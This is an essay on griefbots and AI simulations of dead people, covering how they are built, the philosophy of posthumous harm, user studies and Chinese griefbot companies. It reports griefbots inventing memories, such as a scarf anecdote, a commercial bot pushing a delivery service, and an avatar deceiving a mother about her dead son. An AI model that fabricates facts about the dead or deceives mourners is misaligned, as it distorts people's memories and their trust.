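# How AI systems should treat deceased people, their data and their simulated likenesses

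## Kinds of simulation, and whether the dead can be wronged

AI systems can now imitate dead people in writing, speech and video. They also learn from what the dead wrote and answer questions about them. Developers, users, families and courts therefore have to decide what these systems may do with a dead person's words, voice, face and reputation.

Suppose a retired chemistry teacher dies and leaves twenty years of text messages, some voicemails, a public blog about her garden and a private diary on her laptop. Her daughter uploads the messages to an online service and chats with a program that writes much as her mother did. Her son gives the voicemails to a speech model, which reads a poem at the memorial in a voice very like hers. The blog went into the training text of several general-purpose chatbots years ago. A former pupil asks one of those chatbots why the school dismissed the teacher,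 and gets an answer that may be false.

The daughter's program is a griefbot, an AI system that converses as, or about, a particular dead person, usually for someone who knew them. Other writers call it a deadbot, a thanabot, a ghostbot or a postmortem avatar. The son has made a voice clone, a speech model conditioned on recordings of one person so that it can produce new sentences in that person's voice. Both are simulated likenesses, a term for any AI-made imitation of a real person's face, voice, body or way of speaking. The messages, voicemails, blog and diary are the teacher's digital remains. A griefbot can speak in the first person ("I miss you") or the third ("she loved tulips"). Researchers also call these two modes reincarnation and representation.

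Griefbots are older than the current generation of models. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, trace them to prototypes of the mid-2010s, including a chatbot that Eugenia Kuyda made in 2016 from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. Griefbots drew wide attention in 2021, when the press reported that Joshua Barbeau had used a website called Project December to talk with a simulation of his fiancée, eight years after her death.

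### How a text griefbot works

A modern griefbot starts from a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict likely next words. Before anyone adapts it, the model has little or no information about the teacher. Builders have three common ways to make its output resemble hers, and they often combine them.

The quickest kind of simulation needs no training. The builder writes a description (born in 1948, taught chemistry, dry sense of humour, signs off with two kisses) and perhaps adds some sample messages. The software places this text, called the prompt, before whatever the daughter types, and the model continues the conversation as such a person plausibly would. But a page of description leaves out nearly all of a life, so if the daughter asks about a family holiday in 1987, the model will make up one that a teacher of that age might have taken.

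Retrieval adds passages from the teacher's own messages to the model's prompt. The software splits the message archive into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the daughter's question in the same way, then copies the few passages with the closest vectors into the prompt. Unless the builder sets a minimum similarity score, the software returns the closest passages even if the teacher never mentioned the holiday she asks about. It might return a message about a different trip, and the model would then base its answer on that.

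Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The builder arranges the archive into pairs, each with a message that someone sent to the teacher and the reply she wrote, and continues the training on these. If *x* is the incoming message and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the successive pieces of her reply, training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁),

which means that her actual replies become more probable. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) builds this method into its definition of the technology. The formula measures resemblance to the replies in the archive. Nothing in it measures whether a new sentence is true, and a few thousand messages teach a model someone's turns of phrase far more dependably than the facts of their life. So fine-tuning can make an invention harder to spot, because the invention arrives with the right nickname and the right punctuation.

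A daughter might ask a simulation of her mother a question that the archive doesn't answer, such as "Did you ever forgive Dad?" A model working from a description will probably answer as a kindly mother would. A model with retrieval may find a cheerful message about the father's sixtieth birthday and infer forgiveness from it. A fine-tuned model may produce "Years ago, love xx". The daughter has learned nothing about her mother from any of these answers, though she may well feel that she has.

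Builders can limit the problem by instructing the model to answer only from the archive, but its replies will then be repetitive and it will often have no answer. If they let it extrapolate, it will sometimes drift out of character. Spitale and Germani think a griefbot will inevitably produce statements the real person never made. They mention two stricter remedies, confining an avatar to the person's recorded words or giving the family a veto over its output. The company StoryFile already sells something close to the first, interactive interviews in which a viewer's questions call up video that the person recorded while alive. This prevents invented statements but not every kind of error, since a remark made to one listener in 2009 can mislead another when it is played in answer to a different question.

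### Who has a stake

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, distinguish the data donor, whose data go into the simulation, the data recipient, who holds those data after the death, and the interactant, who is meant to use the result. The teacher is the donor, and her daughter is both recipient and interactant. This overlap is common but awkward, because the person who controls access to the archive is also the one who most wants to open it. In other families, the recipient is the estate, meaning the heirs or legal representatives who control the dead person's property, or a technology company that stores the messages.

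The two researchers used invented scenarios to show how these interests can conflict, and Nowaczyk-Basińska described them in Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital 'ghosts' of the dead?*. In one, an older man secretly buys a twenty-year subscription to a griefbot of himself, hoping to comfort his adult children. After the funeral, they start receiving notifications inviting them to talk to him, although only he consented to the arrangement. In another, a woman asks a free griefbot of her grandmother for the carbonara recipe they used to cook together, and it recommends ordering from a delivery service. The company's interest in revenue works against both the woman and her grandmother's memory. In the third, a dying mother leaves a griefbot for her eight-year-old son. Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict such systems by age until someone shows that they don't harm children.

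Relatives who never use the system also have a stake. Spitale and Germani report that when fans of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an avatar of him, his parents objected that the video "exposed scars" and that nobody had asked them. Siblings may disagree, and one may press another to join in. Some people will have good reason never to hear from the dead person again; Spitale and Germani give the example of a domestic abuse survivor who comes across a simulation of the abuser. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression?* (2025) asks what happens if the dead speak ill of you. Someone insulted by a living person can demand a justification, but someone insulted by a griefbot may not even be able to establish that the dead person held the opinion.

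The people who wrote to the teacher also have an interest, though a less obvious one. Her archive contains their messages, and a builder who fine-tunes on pairs of messages uses their half of the correspondence along with hers. The public has an interest in an accurate record and in being free to discuss the dead, including in ways that an estate would dislike. The former pupil's question about the dismissal falls under this public interest.

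All of these people except the teacher can complain on their own behalf. Whether anyone else has a reason to complain on her behalf depends on whether the dead can be wronged, which philosophers have long disputed.

### Harm after death

Epicurus (341–270 BCE) wrote in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that "everything good and bad lies in sensation", and that death deprives us of sensation. He was arguing against the fear of death, but his reasoning also applies to events after death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026) reconstructs the argument. Only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves. Anything else is good or bad for her only if it causes her to have such experiences. Being dead is not an experience and causes none, so it is not bad for her. By the same reasoning, nothing her daughter does with the messages next year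 can be bad for her either.

Thomas Nagel replied to Epicurus that an event can be bad for someone by depriving them of good things, as when a person lies unconscious through an occasion they would have enjoyed. This may well justify the ordinary belief that death is a misfortune. It does not show that misusing the teacher's diary after her death harms her, because death has already deprived her of every later pleasure the misuse could have taken away. Anyone who thinks the misuse does harm her has to deny that only experience matters.

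Joel Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977) argues that events after a person's death can harm her. On his account, a person suffers harm when someone invades one of her interests, and she has an interest in a thing when she has a stake in how it turns out. He takes from W. D. Ross a distinction between fulfilling a want, which happens when the thing wanted comes about, and satisfying it, which happens when the person feels content because she believes it has. Interests depend on fulfilment, so a comforting but false report that her children are flourishing does not give a mother what she wants. Many interests, such as those in personal achievement and enjoyment, end when the person dies. Posthumous interests are those she had while alive that events after her death can still fulfil or defeat, such as interests in her reputation, a cause or her family's welfare.

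Feinberg's best argument starts with the living. If someone spread lies about him in a remote part of the country and he never found out, he thinks the lies would plainly injure him. If so, a person can be harmed without knowing it. He then imagines a man who spends thirty years building an institution, which collapses a month before his death while his friends hide the news from him. In a second version, it begins to fail a month after his death. The man hears nothing in either case, and Feinberg sees no relevant difference between them. In a further version, conspirators who break solemn promises to the man cause the collapse, and Feinberg asks whom they have betrayed, if not him.

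Another puzzle is who suffers the harm. George Pitcher wrote in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) that the dead are "so much dust" (quoted in Franchitti, *I Owe It to Her*). He distinguished the post-mortem person, who is dust, from the ante-mortem person, who lived and cared about things, and argued that the ante-mortem person is the one harmed. On his view, slandering a woman after her death makes it true that, while she was alive and cared about her good name, it was going to be damaged. Feinberg later adopted this view.

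Critics suspect that Pitcher's view relies on backward causation. He replied that it does not, because if the world ended during the next presidency, that would make it true now that the current president is the second to last. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, objects that if it is already true that a later event will happen, the event cannot fail to happen, and the future is no longer open. Many philosophers would resist that step, since "it will happen" does not obviously entail "it must happen". Hauskeller's other objection is harder to answer. If someone's masterpiece burns after her death, turns up in a copy two centuries later, and is then forgotten again, Pitcher seems committed to calling her life bad, then good, then bad, with no date at which the verdict is final. A defender can answer that the life had one value all along and that only our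 knowledge of it changed, but this makes how well a person lived depend on events a thousand years off. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* argues that if timeless truths suffice for harm, then a king who ruins an economy in 1900 has already thwarted a woman whose laundromat fails in 2020, before she has any interests to thwart.

Hauskeller distinguishes harming someone from wronging them. He compares harming to kicking, which requires the person to be there, and wronging to remembering or vilifying, which doesn't. On his view, breaking a deathbed promise can seriously wrong the dead person without harming them.

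Ernest Partridge, writing in 1981, moved further towards the Epicurean view but tried to keep our duties concerning the dead. He argued that an interest needs someone to hold it, and after death there is nobody. *The interests of the dead* quotes his summary of the absurdity he saw in the opposing view: "We owe X to P, and there is no P". Partridge still thought it wrong to break wills and slander the dead, and he used Alfred Nobel to explain why. Nobel endowed his prizes because he trusted later generations to honour a will. Had his heirs overturned it, his life would have been no different, but they would have weakened a practice that they and everyone else relied on when making their own plans. The living therefore owe it to one another to respect the wishes of the dead. Partridge conceded Feinberg's point that libel harms either both the dead and the living who are unaware of it, or neither.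 To be consistent, he denied that lies harm a living person who never feels any effect from them, which many readers will find harder to accept than posthumous harm.

### A diary and its author's wish

The teacher's diary can show what these views permit. Spitale and Germani observe that a person might not mind her family reading her diary after her death but object to an AI system generating new statements from it in her name. Suppose the teacher stated this preference on the first page, and her daughter promised to respect it but uploads the diary to make a griefbot anyway. Nobody else knows. The griefbot is gentle, and the daughter finds it comforting.

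An Epicurean has no objection to this on the mother's behalf. The promise spared her worry while she lived, but she can no longer worry, so only the effects on the living matter now. If the griefbot tells the son what his mother thought of his marriage, his distress counts against it. Otherwise, the daughter may continue.

For Feinberg and Pitcher, the daughter has defeated an interest of her mother's if the note expressed one. Feinberg requires a stable, deep-rooted want, which excludes passing desires and even most football fans' strong desire for a victory. A woman's lifelong wish for privacy easily meets that standard, but a wish scribbled in irritation after a news story about griefbots may not. If the interest is real, neither secrecy nor the griefbot's kindness removes the harm. Sentences invented by the model affect a further interest, because they can change how others think of the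 mother in a way that the family's reading of the diary as she left it would not. *Privacy law and the dead* treats a related theory, from David Boonin's book *Dead Wrong*, as a possible foundation for a legal right to privacy after death.

This account identifies a harm but does not settle how much weight it should get, so a strong enough reason, such as evidence of a crime in the diary, could justify overriding the note. If the teacher had asked for a griefbot, refusing to make one would defeat her wish, though her children could still decline to use it. Feinberg objects to falsely blackening a dead person's reputation, and an accurate answer to the pupil's question about the dismissal does not do that, however much the teacher would have disliked it. A dead person's claim does not obviously weaken with time, since the ante-mortem person is the same person whether she died last year or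 three centuries ago.

Partridge's account is concerned with everyone now keeping a diary, rather than with the mother alone. If families and companies routinely ignored notes like hers, people would write less candidly or burn what they had written. That is a good reason for a general rule, though the rule could lapse after some decades if living people are content for their own wishes to lapse too. It is a weaker reason against a breach by one daughter whose secret never gets out, because an undiscovered breach does not reduce anyone's confidence that their own wishes will be followed. Partridge could reply that people who have taken a sound rule to heart do not reconsider it whenever they are unobserved, and that the rule works partly because of this loyalty. A company, unlike the daughter, handles thousands of diaries under a policy that the people now writing them can read, so Partridge's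 account has much the same implication as Feinberg's, that the company should leave the diary out.

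## Studies of people talking to a simulated relative

Researchers have only begun to study how griefbots affect the people who talk to them. In 2023 Anna Xygkou and colleagues published *The "Conversation" about Loss*, an interview study of how chatbots had supported people in grief. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) cites it among the work suggesting that simulations of the dead give mourners a feeling of unconditional presence and a private place to talk. But interviewees can report only what they remember of their conversations and are willing to share. In May 2026 a team at the University of Colorado Boulder published a study in which they observed people as they talked to such simulations. The team knew of no earlier user study of people's hands-on experience with these systems.

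### First person and third person compared

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) takes its question from a scheme in *Generative Ghosts* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker, who is also an author of the Colorado study. Morris and Brubaker described AI systems that are trained on a dead person's data, produce new content and may even take actions by themselves. They identified seven choices that designers of these systems face. The examples here use the retired chemistry teacher and her family.

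| Dimension | The choice | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The person authorises the griefbot herself, or someone else makes it | The teacher sets it up in her last year, or her daughter does so after the funeral |
| Deployment timeline | It runs before the death and carries on, or starts only afterwards | It already answers her email while she is alive, or nobody meets it until she has died |
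| Anthropomorphism | It speaks as the person or about her | "I love tulips", or "she loved tulips" |
| Multiplicity | There is one version, or several for different audiences | Her children and her former pupils share a griefbot, or get one each |
| Cutoff date | It stays as it was, or takes in new information | It has no information about a grandchild born later, or it asks after him |
| Embodiment | It is a chatbot, or has a richer or physical form | It writes in a text window, or moves about as a robot |
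| Representee type | It simulates a human or a non-human | It imitates the teacher, or her dog |

The Colorado researchers varied only anthropomorphism. They recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 through social media and participant referrals. All had lost a close relative or friend and were willing to talk to an AI version of that person. Ten chose a grandparent, two a parent, one a stepfather, and none a partner or child. These counts come from the paper's list of participants, which the rest of the paper sometimes contradicts. For example, the person listed as one woman's grandmother is described as her mother in one passage and her sister in another.

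Before the session, each participant filled in a short survey about the dead person's character, way of talking and relationship with the participant. The simulation used these answers and any details participants added at the start of the session, but no archive of messages. It was therefore the quickest kind of griefbot described in the previous section, a general model working from a description.

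The sessions took place on Zoom and lasted about an hour. One researcher stayed on camera with the participant. Another, whom the participant had met at the start, turned off their camera, copied each message into ChatGPT, checked the GPT-4 model's reply, and pasted it into the Zoom chat, an arrangement designers call a Wizard of Oz set-up. This researcher had expected to edit the replies heavily but made only light changes. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds to arrive. Participants spent about 20 minutes each with a first-person version and a third-person version, in random order, and then compared the two in an interview.

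Metzger (2026), in *Artificial resurrection*, reports that the team had expected people to find the simulations creepy. Most did not, and they generally found the first-person version the more compelling of the two. A man who had lost his grandfather said it "felt like I was actually talking with my grandpa". One woman spoke of "getting the closure I needed so bad". Another remembered her grandmother promising to visit her after death, and thanked the simulation for keeping the promise. A participant who had lost a friend was amazed to hear something "in her voice", although the session was entirely in typed text. Manning and colleagues do not report how many participants held each preference, so the size of the majority is unknown.

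Some participants liked the third-person version. A woman whose mother had died five years earlier preferred it because it "felt less like impersonating", and called the first-person version "almost too real". Another participant thought the third-person version was more like her grandmother, who tended to give monologues and rarely conversed. But one man found it awkward when it introduced itself as a representative of his grandfather. He felt as though somebody he barely knew had come to speak for a dead relative.

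The choice between "I" and "she" mattered less than the researchers had expected. In several sessions, people began calling the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" immediately after it had introduced itself as a narrator. One man asked it, as his grandfather, whether he was on the right path in life. It replied with what his grandfather would have told him, and he accepted the answer and carried on. Nobody treated a first-person simulation as a narrator. One participant said, "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you.'" Developers therefore can't rely on third-person wording to prevent impersonation.

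### Sounding right and being right

Participants cared most about whether a reply sounded like the person. One man stopped believing in the simulation of his stepfather after it used a greeting his stepfather would never have used. The simulation had his stepfather's background right, but he said he "just couldn't get back into it". A woman whose grandmother used to call her "mija" noticed other Spanish endearments that her grandmother never used, but let them pass. Length and pace mattered too. One participant found the replies "too dry" and "too long", more like email than the short texts she was used to exchanging. Manning and colleagues conclude that their participants put emotional accuracy ahead of factual accuracy. They suggest that designers consider attributes besides point of view, such as familiar wording, emotional tone and conversational rhythm. They think the relationship itself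 matters more than any of these, since the same reply can comfort one mourner and leave another unmoved.

This finding needs caution because GPT-4 had few facts to get right. Nearly all its information about the dead person came from the participant within the same hour. Participants often asked about things they had forgotten or had never known, so they could not tell whether the answers were right. One was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered how the bot had come up with it. Most people who look after others would probably find that question apt, because it is warm and seems personal but depends on no fact about the participant or the relative. The study gives good evidence that people can feel close to a dead relative through sentences like this one, but no evidence that invented facts are harmless, since nobody later asked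 participants what they had come to believe.

Many participants worried about what would happen if they kept using the system. One preferred the first-person version but feared she would come to rely on it, and compared this to people falling in love with AI characters. A man said he might not like who he would become after months of use. More often, they worried about other people. One woman was moved by her own conversation but thought her brother, who was still asking months later how their grandmother could have done this to him, might become addicted to looking for an answer. These are predictions by people who had used the system for 40 minutes, and Manning and colleagues suspect they partly reflect general anxieties about AI.

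The participants were also an unusually safe group to study. More than half had lost the person at least five years earlier, and only two within the past year. Five had been about 14 or younger when the person died. Anyone who found the idea repellent had no reason to volunteer. A researcher sat with them throughout, another read every message before it arrived, and both versions stopped after 20 minutes. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model that answers instantly at any hour might affect people quite differently. Manning and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and ask for studies of repeated use and of families who share a griefbot.

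### Months of use in China

Li and Lan, at Fudan University in Shanghai, studied something closer to ordinary use. For a study published in March 2026, they interviewed 26 people in China who had talked with a griefbot, by text or voice, for at least a month. The median length of use was between six and seven months, and two people had used one for two years. Interviewees were between 17 and 40, and twenty were women. Thirteen had simulated a grandparent and seven a parent. The others had simulated a boyfriend, a brother, an uncle, a friend, a teacher and a celebrity they admired.

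Most of Li and Lan's interviewees used general-purpose chatbots rather than a specialist company. Seventeen used ByteDance's Doubao, alone or alongside something else, and others used DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Users of a general chatbot write the description of the dead person themselves, so they control what goes into it. One woman wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love. A man supplied his friend's pet phrases. Another interviewee, called S17 in the study, entered warm memories of her grandmother, some regrets from her grandmother's youth and details of her illnesses, but left out anything she thought would shame the family.

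When a reply seemed unlike the relative, users corrected the simulation and seldom gave up. One woman told the simulation of her father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man whose simulated uncle forgot things attributed this to his uncle's age. Explaining mistakes away is an understandable way to protect an experience one values, but it makes the simulation very hard to discredit, because mistakes as well as accurate replies can be taken as true to the person.

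Users' memories seemed to change as well. One said that much of what she remembered about her grandmother was vague when she tried to recall it on her own, and that talking to the simulation had "deepened the precious memories between us". Li and Lan explain that the user enters certain memories, the model builds its replies from them, and the user encounters those memories repeatedly while the ones she left out fade. The woman who had corrected her simulated father said she would "gradually forget" his sternness and stubbornness, because she did not want him to become like that.

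In S17's case, the agent may have added a memory rather than left one out. She was 29 and had spent six months talking to her simulated grandmother on Doubao, with a voice made from old recordings. When she showed it an old photograph, it described a very windy day when her grandmother had told her to put on her scarf, but S17 had refused and "wrapped it all around my neck instead". S17 could not remember this. She told the interviewers that it felt vague, and asked whether she had forgotten a real event or "did the agent invent it?"

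The model almost certainly made the story up, as a model might make up the chemistry teacher's 1987 holiday. A windy day, a stubborn child and a scarf are plausible details for a family anecdote, especially if the picture showed a scarf. Unless S17 had typed the story in herself, the model had no information about that day, so the story could be true only by luck. Whoever took the photograph might remember the weather, but asking the griefbot wouldn't help, because it would probably just add more detail.

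Li and Lan describe a progression from stronger memories, through idealised ones, to a late stage in which real and generated memories blur. They connect it with what Andrew Hoskins, in *The new reality of memory*, calls the "third way of memory", a mixture of human recollection and algorithmic output in which AI can even replace human control over what to remember and forget. Their evidence for the progression is thin. They relied on interviews of 40 minutes to an hour, with no record of what participants remembered before they began talking to a simulated relative and no comparison group of mourners who had only looked at photographs. S17 had a doubt rather than a false memory. But interviews are badly suited to finding false memories. Someone who had come to remember the scarf story as real would have told it as a fond recollection, and the interviewers would have had no reason to question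 it.

### Mnemonic distortion

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this danger mnemonic distortion. In *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (Philosophy & Technology, November 2026), she defines it as an epistemic harm, meaning a harm to someone as a person who knows things. It occurs when generated misrepresentations of a dead person enter our memory of them and partly shape our idea of them. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) quotes Ward describing the outcome as "reshaping or, at worst, replacing our memories" of the person we wanted to remember.

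The argument depends on what Ward calls boundary conflation. Some of a griefbot's replies repeat what the person wrote, some extend it, and others have no basis, but all of them appear in the same window, in the same style and apparently from the same speaker. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author one knows well. The reader recognises much of the book as correct and therefore trusts the parts that are new to her. If some of those parts are unmarked fabrications, she ends up with a false picture of the author. By this reasoning, a griefbot becomes more dangerous as its imitation improves, because its accurate replies lead the user to trust the fabricated ones.

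Ward thinks several things increase the risk for mourners. Users tend to overestimate how accurate language models are, they trust a source that responds more than a static one, and grief can impair thinking. Wanting only closeness, not information, doesn't protect mourners. Someone who asks her simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought of it, even if she didn't want one. A photograph can't have this effect because it contains no new claims. Ward thinks the risk depends on how people design griefbots, and does not claim that they always distort memory.

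Memory was never a faithful record, which is an obvious objection to the claim that griefbots distort it. Psychologists have long described remembering as reconstruction, and families improve their stories with each telling. In Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?* a grieving memory scientist admits to having no good reason to trust memories of a loved one who has died. Ward concedes all of this and claims only that griefbots distort memory by a distinctive process, so the remaining question is whether they do.

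Suppose the chemistry teacher's son tells his sister that their mother once drove through the night to fetch him from a school trip. He may have the year wrong or have exaggerated the distance, but he was there, so the story has some connection with what happened. His sister has also known for forty years how much to discount his stories. If the griefbot produces the same anecdote, it doesn't come from anyone's memory of the event, yet the sister hears it as her mother's own account. She isn't used to discounting what her mother says, and her mother's word about her own life would normally settle the matter.

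The contrast with imagination is less clear. The daughter might lie awake working out what her mother would have said about her divorce. She knows she is making up the words, which gives her some protection, but people do lose track. Studies have found that imagining an event can make people more confident that it happened, an effect psychologists call imagination inflation. A mourner who has imagined her mother's forgiveness every night for a year may be no better off than one who typed the question into a chatbot. Mourners have always revised their general sense of what someone was like to suit themselves, so Ward's case is stronger for particular episodes, like the scarf.

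When someone tells a family story, relatives can correct it, for example by saying that the trip was to a hospital, not with the school, and that their father drove. In the Fudan interviews, Li and Lan found that people valued griefbots partly because nobody else was present, and some kept their use secret. This privacy lets mourners speak freely, but it also keeps away the only people who could tell them that an event in the griefbot's stories never happened.

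Controlled experiments show that AI-generated text can alter memory, though none of them involved bereavement. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested 200 people in simulated crime-witness interviews under four conditions: a control, a survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, and a chatbot running on a large language model. Suggestive questioning by the language-model chatbot increased false memories. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study that Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno reported in September 2026. They asked two consumer AI systems to summarise short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian, and 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. When people who had watched a clip then read a summary with a wrong detail, their memory shifted towards the text.

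It is unclear how far these results apply to memories of a dead parent. A daughter has thousands of memories of her mother, so one sentence from a chatbot is unlikely to make her remember a strict woman as easy-going. But she may remember very little of a single afternoon in 1987, and there is no recording to check. The experiments also used strangers and car crashes, where participants had no particular wish for the false version to be true, whereas S17 might well have wanted the scarf story to be true. A reasonable guess is that griefbots can plant false memories of individual episodes fairly easily, but can change how someone remembers a person's character only slowly, through repetition and omission. The Colorado and Fudan studies did not measure either effect.

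### Continuing bonds and prolonged grief

Mourners need more than an accurate memory of the dead, and some would give up a little accuracy for comfort. Whether that comfort does them good depends partly on what healthy grieving involves. For much of the twentieth century, many clinicians followed Freud in thinking that mourners had to detach themselves from the dead and form new attachments. Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman challenged this view in *Continuing Bonds* (1996). They argued that many bereaved people keep up a relationship with the person who died, and that this is a natural part of mourning that can help them find meaning in the loss and rebuild their ties with others.

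Bereaved people very commonly maintain a bond with the person who died. *Older Adults' Conduct of Everyday Life After Bereavement by Suicide* describes people who talk to a picture of the dead person, light candles or celebrate a birthday, often while those around them avoid the subject or tell them to stop grieving. Sensing the dead person nearby is not in itself a sign of illness. In *A qualitative analysis of loss-related memories after cancer loss*, a third of people with a grief disorder and a quarter of those without one had felt, while remembering, that the dead person was present.

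A griefbot might be another way to keep such a bond. In *Communing with the Dead Online*, Krueger and Osler (2022) point out that people have always grieved with the help of technology, from shrines to saved voicemails, and argue that a chatbot could help some mourners sustain "habits of intimacy". A griefbot gives some of that routine back to a daughter who used to text her mother every evening. In *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead*, Campbell, Liu and Nyholm deny that a bot can continue the relationship itself but allow that it might support a continuing bond. *Memory and Mimesis in Our Relationships with Posthumous Avatars* (2024) argues that such avatars are likely to suit continuing bonds poorly, especially if an industry develops to sell them.

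The opposing worry concerns prolonged grief disorder, a diagnosis for the minority of mourners whose intense longing for the dead person, or preoccupation with them, persists and disables them. The American psychiatric manual requires at least a year since the death for adults, and the World Health Organization's classification requires at least six months. A griefbot could feed this condition. A mourner who longs for her mother opens the app, feels relief within seconds when it replies in her mother's style, and so learns to open it again the next time. Meanwhile she can put off accepting that her mother will not answer. A photograph never replies, so it doesn't reward her in this way. In 2022 Nora Freya Lindemann argued from concerns like these that regulators should classify griefbots as medical devices, so that makers would have to prove that the bots help people with prolonged grief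 and do not harm them.

In Li and Lan's interviews, griefbot users described both comfort and worries. One woman had confided in a friend about her grandfather's death, only to be told that what was done was done and she had to move on. She could talk to a griefbot at any hour. Another felt guilty because she had thought, while her grandmother was suffering, that death might be a mercy. When she talked to the simulation, she felt that it was forgiving her. "I know it is not real," she said, but it made her feel much better. Participant S17 called her griefbot "a crutch that can support me for a moment". But a man who had recreated a friend was afraid of becoming attached to the simulation and then being hurt again on discovering that it was just an AI. Some users became uneasy when they sensed that the griefbot might start to replace living people.

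People on both sides of this dispute expect griefbots to comfort users at first, whether the bots support a healthy bond or work like a drug that mourners come to depend on. A pleasant twenty-minute Zoom session therefore can't show which side is right, and neither can interviews with people who have chosen to continue. Li and Lan found their interviewees in online groups that discuss digital mourning and required at least a month's use. That minimum excluded anybody who tried a griefbot for a week, felt dreadful and deleted it. People too absorbed in a griefbot to spend an hour with a researcher probably didn't volunteer. Li and Lan suggest that recruiting online may explain why their interviewees were so positive.

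To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign willing mourners to a griefbot or to something comparable, such as writing letters to the dead person, then measure their grief on a standard scale over many months and keep in touch with those who dropped out. The nearest experimental result that Li and Lan cite is from Albers and Hassenzahl, who found in 2024 that conversations about death with a specially designed chatbot reduced people's death anxiety, though that chatbot did not imitate anyone. Both the Colorado and the Fudan researchers ask for long-term studies. The Fudan pair also want clinicians to take part and watch for difficulty in disengaging, persistent avoidance of the reality of the loss, and emotional dependence on the system.

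### What a model should do when asked to play a parent

The Fudan interviews suggest that people often ask an ordinary chatbot to play a dead parent by giving it a few paragraphs of description, much as they would for any other role-play. The developer has no contract covering the parent's data and usually doesn't know how recently the parent died. Neither study justifies refusing all such requests. Nearly everyone who described these conversations found some value in them, and refusing would also turn away people who want to say something they never got to say. But neither study shows that the conversations are safe for a child or for someone whose parent died last week, because both included very few people in similar situations.

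If mourners care mainly about tone, phrasing and rhythm, as the Colorado finding about emotional fit suggests, then a model has little need to invent facts to comfort them, though this conclusion isn't in the paper. When S17 showed it an old photograph, the model could have replied in the grandmother's manner that it was lovely to see the picture again, and asked what S17 remembered of the day. That would have kept the warmth and left S17 to supply the memory. This approach works less well when the user wants an answer. If the teacher's daughter asks, "Did you ever forgive Dad?", replying with a question may look evasive. The honest response is to step out of the role and tell her that nothing she has provided settles it. This will end the illusion for some users, as a single wrong greeting did for one man in Colorado. A false yes might be kinder that evening, but she could repeat the falsehood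 to her father.

To find such errors, someone has to compare the replies with what the user supplied. Developers will not find them by asking users how satisfied they are, because the participants in Colorado approved of replies that felt right, and S17's scarf story was charming. A company that trains its model on users' ratings would therefore reward confident, affectionate inventions and penalise replies stating that the model has no information.

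Having the system talk about the relative in the third person by default is a modest precaution. It suits people who dislike impersonation, including the only participant quoted by Manning and colleagues who is listed as having lost a parent, and it lets others ease into the conversation. But users may well start calling the narrator "Mum" within a minute, so other precautions are needed too.

Li and Lan noticed that when a griefbot contradicted a user's memories or gave an illogical answer, the mistake pulled the user out of the conversation and made them reconsider what they were talking to. These mistakes have given users some protection, but better models make fewer that users can detect. A developer who removes them may have to add deliberate reminders that the user is talking to a simulation. Neither study tested how often these reminders should appear or whether mourners would learn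 to ignore them.

Lindemann's proposal suits a product sold for grief, because the company can state the product's purpose and gather evidence. It is a poor fit for a general chatbot, because a user can make the chatbot simulate her father with one paragraph of instructions, and the developer never sold it as a treatment. Strict rules that covered the specialist services but not Doubao would not have protected most of the people in the Fudan study.

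## Companies that sell griefbots, and China's rules for them

Most people in the Fudan study built a simulated relative themselves on a general chatbot, but a family can also pay a company to build one. Zhang Xinyu, a 47-year-old woman in the Chinese province of Liaoning, was depressed and lonely after her father died of cancer when she went to a firm called Super Brain. AFP's *Checking risks from AI avatars* reports that she can now talk online with an avatar that looks and sounds like him, and that she feels recharged afterwards. Some of her friends called this false comfort and feared that she would never move on. She told AFP that "even if the comfort itself is simulated, the love behind it is real".

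### What companies sell

At the end of 2023, Super Brain charged between 10,000 and 20,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $2,800) for a basic avatar. The size of the griefbot market is harder to establish. AFP cites a value of 4.1 billion yuan (about $600 million) for China's whole "digital human" industry in 2024, up 85 percent in a year. That total includes the virtual presenters who sell goods on Chinese social media, and griefbots are probably a small part of it.

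The person who pays for a griefbot isn't always the one who talks to it. Another family approached Super Brain after a man died in a car accident. His elderly mother, who did not know he was dead, talked on a video call with an avatar that copied his speech and movements so closely that she took it for him. A clip of the call spread widely in April 2026, and a related hashtag drew more than 90 million views on the social network Weibo. The firm's founder, Zhang Zewei, described the call as a "well-intentioned lie" and said that Super Brain always gets consent from the dead person's family. But the man's mother was family too, and she could not have agreed to a simulation of a son she believed was alive.

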